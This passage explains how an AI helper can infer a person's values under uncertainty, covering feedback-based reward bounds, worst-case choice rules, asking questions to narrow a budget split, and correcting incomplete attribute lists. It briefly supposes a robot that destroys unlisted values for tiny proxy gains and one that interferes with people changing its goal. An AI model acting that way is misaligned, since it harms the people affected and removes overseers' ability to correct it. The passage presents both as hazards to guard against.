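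Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a small simulated problem in which Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much she would prefer an agent that always steers right to one that always steers left. The correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, any answer from −0.62 to 1.02 was still possible. Their method gives the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward function compatible with the feedback could have given an error of about 1.64.

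The learner in this experiment already knew which three objects mattered and that none had a negative value. But the range of possible answers included zero, so the feedback didn't even establish which agent Alice preferred. More feedback would have narrowed the range, so this uncertainty is due more to having only six answers than to any permanent limit.

Guarding against the worst case works well when the remaining possibilities are close together. Take the earlier villager, whose weight on health was between 4 and 5. If returns to spending are logarithmic, a helper who splits the budget between health, the forest and promises in the ratio 4.5 : 3.5 : 1 will never lose more than the equivalent of 1% of the budget. This holds even if the villager has no exact weight.

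The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case becomes useless when almost anything is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that might destroy any amount of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. Under the rule, the best choice is to switch the robot off at once, which gains nothing. The rule also gives a far-fetched possibility, such as a villager who hates healthy neighbours, as much influence as a likely one.

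### Asking along the way

A helper can often avoid the problem by asking. In the budget example, the helper can propose a split and ask which good the villager would rather have a little more of, without asking for any weights. If the villager says the forest, its share is too small. Each answer halves the range in which the best split can lie. After three answers, the helper can choose the middle of that range and lose at most the equivalent of about 6% of the budget, whatever the true weights are.

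The studies of kidney allocation found that people's answers waver when the choice is close. That does little harm here, because the villager is close to indifferent only when the proposed split is already nearly right. The wording of the questions is a bigger worry, because it could bias every answer in the same direction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular correction can also make up for an incomplete list. Suppose the robot doesn't waste resources, and at each step the person updates the list to the attributes where a unit of resources would do them the most good. Small improvements in the proxy are then real improvements. If the robot can also keep every unlisted attribute constant, the person can list just the most and least valuable uses of resources at each step, and the process converges on the best possible state.

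These results replace a complete description of someone's values with a series of smaller judgements about what matters most now, which people may find easier. But they still have to make those judgements correctly, which is hard when they overlook something or can never observe it. Keeping unlisted attributes constant is also hard when nobody knows what they are.

The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to change its goal. If the villager sees the first few trees come down and objects, the helper can stop and give the forest more weight, but the objection comes too late if the helper has already felled an old forest in an afternoon.
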